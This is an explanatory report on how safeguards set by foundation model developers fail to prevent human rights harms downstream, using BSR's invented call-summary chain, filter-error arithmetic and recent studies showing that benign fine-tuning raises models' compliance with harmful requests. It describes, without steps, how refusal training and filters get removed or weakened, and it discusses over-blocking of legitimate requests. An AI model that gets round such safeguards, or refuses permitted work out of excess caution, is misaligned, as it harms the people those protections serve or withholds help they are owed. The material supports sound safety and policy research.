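# How Safeguards Set by Foundation Model Developers Can Fail to Prevent Human Rights Harms Downstream

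## How a foundation model reaches the people it affects

A foundation model is a general-purpose AI model that companies use to build many different products. The organisation that trains it, the foundation model developer, normally adds some protections before anyone else can use it. For example, it may train the model to decline certain requests, or filter the text that goes in and out. Downstream developers then build products on the model, and deployers put those products into use with their staff, customers or the public. When the model affects a person's job or medical record, several organisations may stand between that person and whoever designed the protections.

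These protections, or safeguards, can fail people in two ways. They may be too weak or too general for a particular use, or so easy to undo that they are lost somewhere along the chain. They may also block legitimate requests, which can itself restrict a right, such as the right to information. BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) calls both "insufficient or inappropriate safeguards". BSR is a non-profit consultancy and business network whose members include Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, so its staff know the industry well and also advise it.

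### One product, from the lab to the meeting

BSR illustrates the chain with an invented tool that summarizes video calls. A company named AI Lab X trains a general-purpose model, Matrix-1, and sells access to it over the internet. SoftCo, a medium-sized software company, pays for that access. It obtains recordings of people talking about work and fine-tunes the model on them, which means training it further on a small dataset to suit it to one purpose. SoftCo then offers the app on a marketplace for business customers. Z Corp, a large pharmaceutical company, buys the app for its employees, who use it to turn recorded meetings into notes. The chain has five links, starting with the vendor that supplied training data and ending with the employees.

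Knowledge is spread unevenly along this chain. AI Lab X knows how it trained Matrix-1 but very little about meetings at a pharmaceutical company. Z Corp knows its own meetings but may not know what AI Lab X trained the model to refuse. SoftCo sits between them, but because it sells through a marketplace, it may never speak to Z Corp. A software company that sells through resellers may have no contact with its customers at all. If the notes keep going wrong in the same way, a complaint has to pass through two companies before it reaches anyone who can retrain the model. This problem doesn't arise when one company does everything. OpenAI, for instance, trains its own models, builds ChatGPT on them and offers it directly to the public.

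Suppose a Z Corp manager records a call about staff performance, and the summary attributes one employee's mistake to a colleague who was not on the call. The colleague has never opened the app or agreed to its terms, and may not know that the summary exists. BSR makes the same point with the example of a paralegal who uses an AI tool to prepare court documents, which affect a client who is not the tool's user.

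British social workers increasingly use a close real counterpart to the invented tool, AI transcription software that records and summarises their conversations with people in care. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the British Christian charity CARE, 85 local authorities use such tools, which have put false warnings of suicidal thoughts in some people's official records. The figure comes from research by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies data and AI. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports that the institute's researchers interviewed 39 social workers across 17 councils. Many said the tools saved them time, but they differed widely on how accurate the tools were and who was responsible for checking them. The evaluations in use put efficiency ahead of outcomes for people in care. Interviews on this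 scale can show that such errors happen, but not how often. *Scribe and prejudice* (Parker, 2026), written for the institute, describes the tools as potentially transformative but warns of serious consequences where nobody reviews the output properly.

In the social work example, the social worker wanted notes, and nobody asked a model for anything harmful. A sentence that wrongly records suicidal thoughts looks much like any other sentence in a care file. Whether a safeguard in the underlying model could help depends on what the safeguard does.

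### The layers of safeguard

A developer can first reduce harm when it selects the training data, by removing hate speech, pornography or personal details from the text and images. A model trained without such material is less able to reproduce it, whoever runs the model. But training sets are now so large that, in BSR's judgement, nobody can curate or document them thoroughly. Some image models can produce synthetic child sexual abuse material because such material was in their training data.

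Refusal training comes next. In the first phase of training, a model learns to continue text, and it will continue almost anything. The developer then trains it on sample conversations that people have labelled, to teach it how to follow instructions and which ones to decline. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people would prefer. The developer adjusts the original model towards answers that the reward model scores highly. If the samples and preferences consistently favour declining a certain kind of request, the model acquires a habit of declining it. That habit is stored in the weights, the numbers set during training, mixed in with everything else the model has learned. Any later training that changes the weights can therefore disturb it, including SoftCo's training on harmless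 office conversations.

An input filter checks what the user typed before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it. Most are classifiers, smaller models trained to recognise a category of content such as threats or sexual material. Because filters are separate from the main model, the company running them can tighten or loosen them without retraining anything. SoftCo can add its own filters, and is probably better placed than AI Lab X to know what should never appear in meeting notes.

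Account monitoring picks up patterns that a check on a single message would miss. An account that sends two hundred rewordings of the same declined request looks suspicious even if each message looks innocent. The company operating the model can then warn the customer, limit the account or close it. But monitoring requires the company to see the traffic, which for a call-summary tool consists of other people's conversations, so the safeguard itself reduces their privacy.

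The last layer is the terms of use, which are contractual rules about what customers may do with the model. They work only if somebody discovers a breach and acts on it, but they still matter for uses that no filter would flag. In one of BSR's examples, a model is built into an electricity supplier's control panel, and a misread instruction cuts off the power. Nothing in the text of the instruction is objectionable, but a rule against using the model in critical systems would have covered this use.

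Developers increasingly combine refusal training, filters and monitoring so that one layer can catch what another misses, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Attackers still succeed at a high rate. Apart from the terms of use, these layers mainly target forbidden content, so they do little for the colleague blamed in the inaccurate summary. That colleague's protection depends on how well SoftCo tested its app and whether anyone at Z Corp checks the notes against the recording.

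### Three ways to release a model

Matrix-1 is a hosted model, which means AI Lab X keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send requests and receive answers. Every layer described above can operate on it.

Some developers also offer a fine-tuning service for their hosted models. The customer uploads examples, the developer trains an adjusted copy on its own machines, and the customer uses that copy over the internet. The developer can inspect the examples first and keep its filters and monitoring running afterwards. But although the customer never sees the model's weights, it gains some influence over them, and therefore over the refusal training.

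The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can download, run and change them. If AI Lab X had released Matrix-1 this way, SoftCo could have built the same app without AI Lab X learning that SoftCo existed. People often call such models "open source", though that term strictly implies publishing the code and training data too. BSR lists several advantages of open release: outside researchers can examine the model for faults, small firms can compete with rich ones, and a wider range of people can adapt it. Z Corp might also prefer an open-weight model for privacy, since it could run the model on its own machines and would not need to send recordings of its meetings to anyone. But the developer cannot recall copies that others have downloaded, and it can do almost nothing about an altered version that someone else publishes.

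The table sets each safeguard against each type of release and names who is able to switch it off.

| Safeguard | Hosted model | Hosted model with fine-tuning service | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection of training data | The developer, by retraining | The developer; a customer can add some missing material through its own examples, if the service accepts them | Anyone with the skill and data to train the missing material back in |
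| Refusal training | The developer; users may find ways around it but cannot remove it | The customer, in its own copy, on purpose or by accident | Anyone who downloads the weights |
| Input and output filters | The developer, or a customer to whom it gives that setting | The developer, or a customer to whom it gives that setting | Whoever runs the model; the developer's filters do not come with the weights |
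| Account monitoring | The developer or its hosting partner | The developer or its hosting partner | Whoever runs the model; the developer has no accounts to watch |
| Terms of use | The developer; a customer who breaks them can lose access | The developer; a customer who breaks them can lose access | No one formally, but the developer cannot cut off a user who ignores the licence |

Removing refusal training can mean further training on new examples or directly changing the model's internal workings. Both methods change the weights, so both require some form of access to them. Models in the open-weight column can still have safeguards. SoftCo could run one behind strict filters and monitor its customers' accounts carefully. But SoftCo would decide whether to do this, as would every other company that downloaded the model, and some may choose not to. For this reason, the *International AI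 Safety Report* describes the limits on safeguarding and monitoring open-weight models as fundamental.

### What companies owe to the people affected

The usual standard for judging companies along such a chain is the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. Under the Principles, states have a duty to protect people against abuse, and companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. This means that companies should not infringe other people's rights and should deal with any harm in which they are involved. The responsibility covers every internationally recognised right and applies to companies of any size, beyond what national law requires. The Principles create no new obligations in international law.

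A company meets the responsibility largely through human rights due diligence. It looks for the harm it may do to people, acts on what it finds, checks whether the action worked and reports on it. Ordinary corporate risk management, by contrast, looks at risks to the company. Due diligence should begin as early as possible in a new activity and be repeated as conditions change, so a foundation model developer should make its first assessment well before release.

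A company that cannot address every harm at once should begin with the most severe. Severity depends on scope (how many people the harm affects), scale (how serious it is for them) and remediability (how far they can be restored to the position they were in before). If the call-summary tool regularly muddles the list of tasks at the end of a meeting, it affects thousands of people slightly, and a quick edit repairs the damage. If it writes a false warning of suicidal thoughts into one person's care record, it affects only that person, but the harm may be grave, and a correction may come too late if other officials have already copied the entry or acted on it.

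BSR observes that with generative AI, scope is almost always large because so many people use the products, while scale and remediability depend heavily on the setting. Foundation model developers know least about the setting, so they have difficulty assessing scale and remediability. Under the Principles, good done in one place does not offset a failure to respect rights in another, so the hours that social workers save do not make up for a false entry in someone's file.

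### Causing, contributing and being linked

Several companies were involved in the call-summary tool, and the Principles distinguish three ways a company can be involved in a harm. Ruggie (2016), who drafted the Principles as the UN's special representative, stressed in a letter that each kind of involvement carries a different responsibility.

A company causes a harm when its own acts or omissions are enough to bring it about. The company must stop or prevent the harm and provide a remedy to the people who suffered it. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Risk Mitigation* (2025) gives the example of a security firm that designs an AI surveillance tool and uses it on political dissidents.

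A company contributes to a harm when it enables or encourages someone else to cause it. An app developer contributes, for example, if it puts no safety filters on its chatbot and users then produce child sexual abuse material with it. The company must end its own contribution and help provide a remedy. It must also use any leverage it has (the ability to change the behaviour of the party causing the harm) to reduce the harm that remains.

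A company is directly linked to a harm when it has not contributed to it, but the harm is connected to its products or services through a business relationship. BSR gives the example of a developer whose chatbot has robust protections that determined people still get around to spread disinformation. In such cases the company should use its leverage, try to gain more if it has too little, and consider ending the relationship if that fails. It may help with a remedy but has no duty to do so.

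The duty to provide a remedy therefore depends on whether a company contributed to a harm or is only linked to it, and for a foundation model developer that depends largely on its safeguards. BSR takes three considerations from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, which applies the Principles to technology companies: whether the company made the harm easier to commit, whether its design or marketing encouraged the harm, and how good its due diligence was. Due diligence matters because a company that knew or should have known of a problem and did nothing may count as a contributor. If Z Corp dismisses the wrong person because of a bad summary, it has caused the harm. SoftCo has probably contributed if it advertised the notes as reliable enough for personnel files without testing them. AI Lab X is probably only linked, but it moves towards contributing if it already knew that Matrix-1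 confuses speakers and told nobody.

This leaves much to judgement. A flowchart in the same guide includes the question of whether a company's due diligence is "of sufficient quality" but gives no threshold. BSR concedes that the categories have no sharp boundaries and that a company's position can change over time. A developer has an interest in rating its own safeguards as sufficient. The United Nations warns companies in the commentary to Principle 17 not to assume that due diligence will by itself absolve them of liability.

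The test is even harder to apply to open weights, because a developer may have no contract with the people who download its model and may not know who they are. The Principles define business relationships broadly enough to include any entity directly linked to a company's products. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, went further when it updated its guidelines for multinational companies in 2023. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the new text covers those who receive, license, buy or use a company's products, along with foreseeable misuse, and recognises that a company can contribute to harm done by individual users. It also calls for measures before and at the point of sale. This timing is decisive for an open-weight developer. AI Lab X can threaten to close SoftCo's account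 at any time while it hosts Matrix-1. If it publishes the weights, it loses nearly all of its leverage on the day of release, and its responsibility depends mostly on what it did before then.

According to the law firm Freshfields, the OECD's *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* now explicitly applies the same three-part test to AI. Civil society groups had pressed for more. OECD Watch, in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, calls the guidance useful but regrets that it does not identify the many risks AI poses to people and the environment.

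### The rights most at stake

B-Tech's *Taxonomy of Human Rights Risks Connected to Generative AI* classifies possible harms in human rights terms. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *B-Tech publishes foundational papers on generative AI* presents it as a way to focus attention on specific harms to people's dignity and equality. BSR worked with B-Tech on the taxonomy and based its own assessment partly on it. Five of the rights it covers come up repeatedly where safeguards are the issue. The examples that follow are hypothetical and come from BSR.

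A developer may train a chatbot on data containing home addresses and bank details, which the chatbot then repeats to anyone who asks about a named person. This puts people's privacy at risk even if they have never used a chatbot. Differential privacy, a training technique that limits how much a model can learn about any one individual, would reduce that risk.

Safeguards that work better for some groups than for others put the right to non-discrimination at risk. A developer tests and tunes its model in English, other European languages and Standard Arabic, but not in Palestinian Arabic. Public bodies then use a chatbot built on that model to advise on health insurance and benefits. The chatbot gives Palestinian Arabic speakers invented instructions, which delays their access to services. Researchers on the Ada Lovelace study also warned, as Social Work Today reported, that summaries generated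 by transcription tools could give biased accounts of people in care.

In the example for bodily security, somebody uses a speech tool to clone the voice of a victim's relative and ask the victim to come to a place where attackers are waiting. The foundation model developer has not trained the model to decline requests to imitate particular people, and the company that built the tool has not added its own check.

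Safeguards can also restrict access to information by blocking too much. For example, a user may have a legitimate reason to ask a chatbot why a racial slur is offensive, but get no answer because the system treats any mention of the slur as hateful. BSR treats this as a conflict between the rights to access information and to be free from discrimination. A company should then ask whether the restriction is necessary and whether a less intrusive one would work.

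The assessment has no separate heading for children's rights, but they are involved in its gravest example, which BSR lists under privacy. In it, people use an image tool to put real children's faces on nude bodies. The developer did safety training but never had testers try as hard to break it as a determined offender would. The company that built the tool did not filter prompts, and the deployer provided no way to report the images. By the UN's criteria, the harm is severe even if it affects few children, because it is serious for each of them and nobody can reliably withdraw an image once people start sharing it.

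## What human rights assessments say about safeguards in the model

In most of these examples the foundation model developer left something undone. BSR thinks that fixing the model, so that every product built on it improves, works only up to a point. It concludes that comprehensive mitigation at the level of the foundation model "may not be possible or appropriate", and it supports these two claims in different ways.

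### The argument from context

Whether full mitigation is possible depends on what the developer can know. When AI Lab X trains Matrix-1, nobody has settled what the model is for, and some models that begin as pure research later end up in products. After release, AI Lab X is several steps removed from users and sees little of what they do. Seeing more would be of limited use unless AI Lab X also understood what it saw. The same model may answer patients' questions in a hospital and applicants' questions in a benefits office, and an AI company may employ nobody who can judge a mistake in either place.

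Whether a safeguard in the model is appropriate depends on its effects downstream. BSR gives the example of the sentence "I will kill you", which a chatbot that teaches children should never produce but a tool for writing fiction may have to. If AI Lab X trains Matrix-1 to refuse the sentence everywhere, crime writers get a worse tool. If it doesn't, the company building the tutor has to add its own safeguard to keep the model from threatening children. The harm depends on who reads the sentence and why, which AI Lab X doesn't know when it trains the model.

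BSR concludes that a developer can add only so many general safeguards before it starts to obstruct legitimate products, and that this applies especially to open-weight models, whose developers know less about the uses and can add little after release. Developers of open-weight models do know less, but the claim about these models seems only partly right, because anyone with the skill can loosen an open-weight model that is too strict, whereas customers of a hosted model must accept the limits its developer sets. Excessive caution is therefore less of a problem for downstream developers when the weights are open, while insufficient caution does the public more harm because the developer can't correct it after release.

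### Six risk pathways

BSR uses the term "risk pathway" for a decision or omission by one organisation that can lead to harm further along the chain. It lists six for foundation model developers:

1. Safeguards: the developer's protections are insufficient or inappropriate for the uses that follow.
2. Training techniques: developers often squeeze many people's preferences into a single reward model, which critics think cannot capture the range of human opinion.
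3. Evaluation: the developer tests for too few risks, or finds a problem and changes nothing. Many tests measure what a model can do and leave out what it does to people, so good results can give everyone downstream a false sense of security.
4. Design: technical choices have social effects. In a model that analyses faces, the choice of loss function (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) can change how accurately the model recognises skin or hair colour.
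5. Release: the developer decides who gets access to the model and in what form.
6. Transparency: the developer publishes too little for downstream developers to find and reduce risks themselves.

BSR traces 18 example risks back along the chain. For 13 of them, it names insufficient or inappropriate safeguards as the foundation model developer's pathway, far more often than any other.

"Safeguards" covers many kinds of measures in these cases. In one, a developer sells access to its model without a background check on the buyer, which has a history of supplying authoritarian governments. The buyer then builds a tool that searches CCTV footage for the practices of an outlawed religious minority. Refusal training would not have replaced the background check. In another, the developer doesn't correct its model's preference for men's names, and the bias reappears in a tool that public bodies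 use to screen job applicants.

Safeguards that are strong at release can also weaken later. BSR notes that downstream actors may easily undo technical protections, and that people have removed them from open image generators such as Stable Diffusion. A downstream developer can weaken safeguards unintentionally by modifying a model. The modification changes how the model behaves, so the foundation model developer's tests no longer apply to the product, which is untested unless the downstream developer runs its own tests.

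A safeguard can also work as designed and still interfere with legitimate uses. A developer that blocks toxic language hampers online forum moderators and academics who study hate speech, since both need the model to handle such language. Removing all toxic text from the training data can cause the same problem, because the model may then be unable to recognise toxic text when a moderator asks about it.

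All 13 of BSR's illustrations involve a safeguard that was missing or too weak, and none involves a foundation model developer blocking too much. This leaves a gap in the evidence for the argument from context, which relies on the harm done by blocking too much. BSR describes that harm and gives a few examples but doesn't estimate its size, though researchers who test models with harmless requests have done so.

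### One filter in two products

In an example with invented numbers, a developer runs the same filter in front of its hosted model for every customer. The filter catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 2% of harmless ones.

One customer runs a tutor for children that handles 1,000,000 requests, 100 of them harmful. The filter blocks 90 of the harmful requests and lets 10 through. It also blocks 2% of the 999,900 harmless requests, or 19,998, which is about 222 for each harmful request blocked.

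The filter's 2% error rate on harmless requests isn't especially bad, but harmful requests are so rare in this product that the filter still makes more wrong blocks than correct ones. If p is the harmful share of all requests, the filter makes an average of 0.90 × p correct blocks and 0.02 × (1 − p) wrong ones per request. The two are equal when p is 0.02 / 0.92, or about 2.2%. When p is smaller than that, most of the filter's blocks are mistakes.

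Another customer sells a moderation tool. Forum staff send it posts, and the model labels each one as abusive or acceptable. Half of its 1,000,000 requests contain abusive text. Suppose the filter reacts to that text as it would anywhere else, blocking 90% of the 500,000 abusive posts (450,000) and 2% of the other 500,000 (10,000). It then blocks 460,000 legitimate requests.

A more accurate filter would help the tutor but make the moderation tool worse. At a catch rate of 99%, the filter would block 495,000 of the abusive posts instead of 450,000. These figures illustrate BSR's argument. The developer mistakenly assumed that the words it taught the filter to look for always signal a harmful request, but the moderators' requests contain exactly those words.

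But the totals aren't enough to determine which of these errors matters most. The 10 harmful requests that get through in the tutor might be crude jokes or questions about how to injure a classmate, and a blocked question might be about fractions or a child's own illness.

### When two rights conflict

A child whose question the filter blocks loses access to information, and a child who receives a dangerous answer may lose something worse. For conflicts like this, BSR recommends a method that it calls counterbalancing, which it modelled on the way human rights courts reason about competing rights. The aim is to preserve as much of both rights as possible. The company works through four tests:

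- Legitimacy: does the restriction serve a proper aim and address a precise threat?
- Necessity: could the company achieve the same aim without restricting the right?
- Proportionality: is this the least intrusive restriction that would work?
- Non-discrimination: does the restriction avoid falling unfairly on particular groups?

BSR adds a step it calls "reverting to principle," in which the company identifies the purpose of the restricted right and checks whether people can still achieve that purpose in another way.

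BSR illustrates the method with elections. Developers commonly stop their chatbots from answering election questions, because models invent facts and a voter who believes an invented fact may be unable to vote properly. This aim is legitimate, and voters can find the same information in newspapers or through a search engine. A complete ban may still fail on necessity or proportionality. If the model can reliably give polling dates and candidates' names, the developer has no good reason to withhold them. A stricter rule may be justified in the month of the election.

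BSR acknowledges that the exercise may leave a range of acceptable answers, and suggests consulting the people concerned when it does. Two developers could therefore apply the tests honestly and adopt opposite policies. The method is more useful for identifying careless restrictions than for choosing between carefully considered ones.

The rule against offsetting applies here too, so a company can't tolerate some harm just because the benefits are larger. BSR's reason is that all rights are equally important, so a company has no basis for trading one against another. Another reason is that the people who benefit are usually not the people who suffer, so helping ten thousand children with fractions does not compensate the one child who received a threat.

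Protecting the tutor's users is plainly a legitimate aim, but necessity is harder to show. The company could run all 20,088 blocked requests through a slower, more careful check before any child sees a refusal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that this check releases 95% of the harmless requests and wrongly releases 10% of the harmful ones. About 1,000 harmless requests would then stay blocked instead of 19,998, but 19 harmful requests would get past the filters instead of 10.

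A cost-benefit calculation would only weigh some 19,000 answered questions against nine extra harmful requests. Under BSR's approach, the company may still adopt the second check, since BSR accepts that perfect mitigation is impossible and that some trade-offs between rights are unavoidable. But the company can't treat the 19 harmful requests as offset by the answered questions. It still has to reduce the harm they might do, for example by making sure the model itself declines such requests and by giving children a simple way to tell a teacher about a frightening answer. Proportionality also suggests using different settings for different topics. The company could keep the strict filter for questions about self-harm, where a single miss may do irreparable harm, and use the second check for the rest.

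Non-discrimination requires the company to check error rates for different groups of children as well as the average. A 2% error rate over all harmless requests could consist of 10% among the 100,000 requests from children who write in a minority dialect and about 1.1% among the rest. The total would still be 19,998 wrong refusals, and the overall figure would not show that half of them fell on a tenth of the children.

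The moderation tool is a much easier case. The abusive posts already exist, and forum staff want to find them. Blocking the request protects nobody from the posts and may keep them online longer, which would also harm the people they insult. The filter addresses no precise threat here, so it fails the legitimacy test and there is no need to apply the harder ones.

*Manushya's Statement on the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, written by Linis-Dinco for the Manushya Foundation, a human rights organisation, rejects the idea that human rights violations can be classed as risks at all. Linis-Dinco argues that the language of risk puts people's rights alongside manageable business uncertainties and turns violations into probabilities. The filter example is open to this objection, since it describes 10 children's encounters as a miss rate. BSR's ban on offsetting partly answers the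 objection, because the company still owes something to each child it failed. But a developer has to estimate a filter's errors to choose its threshold, and not counting them wouldn't prevent them.

### Where the argument from context stops

The argument applies only to outputs that are harmful in one product and acceptable in another. No legitimate product needs to produce sexual images of children, so a foundation model developer can train its model to refuse such requests without knowing who will use it. BSR takes a similar view of apps that "undress" people in photographs, which it says violate privacy and human dignity even when customers use them as intended. It also suggests that data suppliers keep sexual imagery and pictures of children out of the same dataset, which they can do without knowing what the eventual product will be.

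Even here the developer has to decide with some care what to prohibit. A ban on generating such material applies everywhere, but companies that look for it on their platforms still need software that can recognise it.

Some uses may be as clear-cut as these outputs. Jakulevičienė, speaking for a group of UN experts on business and human rights, called on states to set red lines for AI systems that are fundamentally incompatible with human rights, according to ReliefWeb, the UN's humanitarian information service. Safeguards in the model are poorly suited to enforcing these lines because a surveillance system's individual requests may look harmless, but a developer can still refuse to supply the customer.

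The argument also assumes that the developer must choose one level of protection for everybody. That is true of refusals trained into published weights, but the developer of a hosted model can run different filters for different customers. AI Lab X could start every customer on strict limits and let the fiction tool apply for looser ones. The tutor would keep the strict limits, and the moderation tool could switch off the check on incoming text and recover its 460,000 jobs. Someone who knows the product would then choose its level of protection.

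Customers can lie to get adjustable limits loosened. Someone who wants abusive material could claim to run a moderation service. AI Lab X would have to check who its customers are and what they do. BSR wants such checks to go well beyond the usual search of sanctions lists and cover a customer's human rights record and the conditions in the country of use.

The default setting also matters a great deal because many downstream developers will never change it. BSR observes that the companies closest to a use are often best placed to spot its dangers but least equipped to deal with them. A small app developer, for example, may have no safety staff. If foundation model developers use the argument from context to justify leaving protection to others, those others may be unable to provide it. BSR instead recommends that foundation model developers help downstream developers meet their responsibilities.

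### What each company cannot see

Dividing the work this way requires the companies to share what they know, but they have few commercial reasons to do so. A foundation model developer must deal with its data suppliers to build a model, whereas it can sell access to thousands of downstream developers without talking to any of them. Competition further discourages sharing, and BSR reports that leading developers have become reluctant to disclose how they built their datasets or trained their models. Developers also have a legitimate reason for secrecy, because a detailed account of a safeguard can help people get around it.

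A deployer that doesn't know its model's safeguards also won't notice when one of them stops working. BSR warns that some deployers spend nothing on safety because they believe the upstream developers have taken care of it. Those developers may assume that deployers will add whatever safeguards their products need. Each belief is reasonable on its own, but together they can leave a product with no protection suited to its use.

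BSR mostly recommends that the better-informed company share what it knows. It says foundation model developers should publish documentation with each model, write guidance on building with it responsibly, and possibly make that guidance a term of the contract. They should also give downstream developers an ongoing way to report problems. Where a harmed person needs a remedy from several companies, BSR proposes a single point of contact, so that the companies can't keep referring the person to one another.

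Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies on the policies they publish, addresses its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* to companies that offer generative AI to consumers. Under the standards, such a company should name the foundation model it uses and explain how it has modified the model. It should also check whether the model's developer took adequate steps against bias, and explain how it decided that the developer's information was trustworthy. If a user needs a remedy from the developer, the company should pursue it on the user's behalf.

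One requirement is that a company reporting how often its service refused requests should count refusals by its own software separately from refusals by the foundation model. If the tutor left many questions about fractions unanswered, its operator could then tell whether to adjust its own filter or complain to its supplier. This only works if the supplier's system clearly signals that the model has refused. A small company can ask for such a signal but has little power to insist on it, so in practice its ability to meet the requirement depends on whether the supplier agrees to provide one.

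The standards are also narrow. Ranking Digital Rights applies them to services that produce text or still images for consumers, which leaves out workplace tools such as SoftCo's. It examines what companies disclose, so a company with poor safeguards could still score well.

### How far to trust the assessment

BSR based its assessment on desk research, interviews and its own human rights assessments of generative AI products from the previous two years. Those earlier assessments are not public, so outsiders can't check what BSR took from them. BSR interviewed people from every part of the industry, along with researchers and civil society groups. It relied on academics and advocacy organisations for the views of people affected by AI products, which the UN's Guiding Principles allow when a company can't consult those people directly.

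BSR also decided against estimating how likely each harm is, because it thought the subject too broad for such an estimate to be informative. Its assessment carefully describes how harm can arise but doesn't show whether weak safeguards or excessive ones do more damage.

BSR has technology companies as members and clients, and it thanks staff at OpenAI and Google, as well as people from civil society organisations, for their input. The argument from context serves the interests of foundation model developers because it limits what anyone can expect of them, but that alone is no reason to dismiss it.

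Readers can check the example of the tutor and the novel without trusting BSR, and BSR does not seem to be defending its members, since it faults the foundation model developer in 13 cases. Its descriptions of how companies behave deserve more caution because they rest partly on the unpublished work.

According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's summary, the UN B-Tech project's papers on generative AI treat thorough due diligence by the developers of advanced foundation models as an important basis for managing risk along the whole chain. This fits BSR's position, but it adds less support than an independent source would, because BSR helped write the papers. In July 2026, B-Tech and BSR also launched a joint programme on building human rights due diligence into AI product design, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026).

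The UN human rights office took a harder line than BSR, which mostly discusses which company should add which protection. The office's report, published on 18 June 2026 (University of Padova Human Rights Centre, *United Nations High Commissioner for Human Rights*, 2026), concerns the duties of states. As summarised in CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, it calls on states to regulate both developers and deployers and to require independent audits and monitoring in real conditions. Where nobody can effectively reduce the risks, states should refrain from deploying the system or prohibit the use. The report names policing, migration and welfare among the areas where stronger limits may be needed.

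In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said that the leading developers have both the responsibility and the ability to reduce risks immediately, according to The Tribune's *At a watershed moment for AI*. He asked them to strengthen automated monitoring of their models and to tell one another which safeguards work. These requests are compatible with the argument from context, because a developer can do both without knowing what each product is for.

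Speakers from outside the main AI-producing countries have used the same facts to demand more of developers. Research ICT Africa's *Human Rights at the drawing board* (2026) describes a B-Tech panel in Geneva that July, where participants observed that most AI products reaching African, Asian and Latin American markets come from elsewhere and take little account of local law, data or labour markets. Companies finish their due diligence before the product arrives. Pria Chetty, who directs Research ICT Africa, argued that a product can meet every rule in the country that designed it and still fail the people who receive it. BSR treats a developer's ignorance of local conditions as a limit on what it can do, while Chetty considers it a fault the developer should correct.

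Chetty proposed writing human rights obligations into the technical specifications that product teams already produce, so that the conditions accompany the product. In BSR's example of the benefits chatbot, the specification could have listed the languages and dialects in which the developer had tested its model. The public bodies would then have seen that Palestinian Arabic was missing before they deployed the chatbot.

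## Experiments on ordinary customisation

Since 2023, researchers have been measuring what harmless fine-tuning, such as SoftCo's training on office conversations, does to a model's refusals.

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two collections of everyday instructions with answers. Both models then gave more harmful answers, on average, than the originals. The team also deliberately weakened models' safeguards with a few harmful examples, which was less surprising. The result for harmless data was more worrying because it applied to companies that had no reason to suspect a problem.

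Other teams soon found the same thing, according to *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025). One saw a Llama-2 model refuse less often after training on school maths problems. Another searched harmless datasets for the examples that most weakened safety, which were mainly lists, bullet points and mathematical formats.

### How much safety a model loses

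Fine-tuning on as few as 100 examples can weaken a model's safeguards. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open-weight models of moderate size, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 100 examples each from the Alpaca dataset. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent the models harmful requests from the HEx-PHI test set and used another model to judge the answers. The share of harmful requests that Llama carried out rose from 6.2% to 75.4%, and Qwen's share rose from 7.3% to 63.6%.

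The team also tried training the models to refuse beforehand, using about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with an explicit refusal. This reduced the compliance rate to zero, but training on the 100 harmless examples then raised it to 59.6% in Llama and 67.5% in Qwen.

These figures come from a harsh form of fine-tuning that can change every weight in the model. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so a developer who ran any general check would have noticed a problem. Qwen lost less than five points on the same test, so a developer might well have shipped it.

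Many developers use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. With LoRA, the same 100 examples left Llama's compliance rate at 2.4% and Qwen's at 4.5%, both lower than before training. After 5,000 examples, the rates rose to 44.8% and 9.1%.

Training on narrower tasks also weakens safeguards. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on school maths problems, and its compliance rate rose from 1.5% to 7.6% after five passes through the data and to 14.5% after 20. Training on database queries instead raised the rate to 28.5% after five passes and 45.0% after 20. Longer training generally improved the models at their tasks, so a developer who looked only at task scores would have had a reason to continue.

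Paramkusham found a much smaller effect in *Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (2026). He used LoRA to adapt three small models to health care, law and finance, on up to 15,000 examples each. In the models that had safety training, the compliance rate rose by only 3.3 points on average. The largest rise was 10.3 points, in Google's Gemma-2 2B after training on health care. The data may explain part of the difference from Guo's results, since many of Paramkusham's examples were exam questions or contract clauses, which are not much like the general requests in Alpaca.

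These teams all did their own fine-tuning, but Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had customised and published. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, eight models scored 4.9 points lower on average than Meta's instruction-trained version at resisting harmful requests. One of the eight is the raw model from before Meta's instruction training, not a customised one, and without it the average loss is about 3.1 points. Individual results ranged from a loss of 14.2 points to a gain of 6.2. Customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B showed no average loss of safety. Han and Takahashi chose well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their averages don't describe the typical published model.

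Larger models may not withstand customisation any better. On *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations where higher scores are safer, a medical version of Qwen3-8B scored 4.50, compared with 5.60 for the original. A model four times the size fell further, from 6.40 to 4.85. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised audio models' rates of compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. However, the researchers selected those recordings with a filter, which an ordinary developer wouldn't do.

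### Scores that depend on luck

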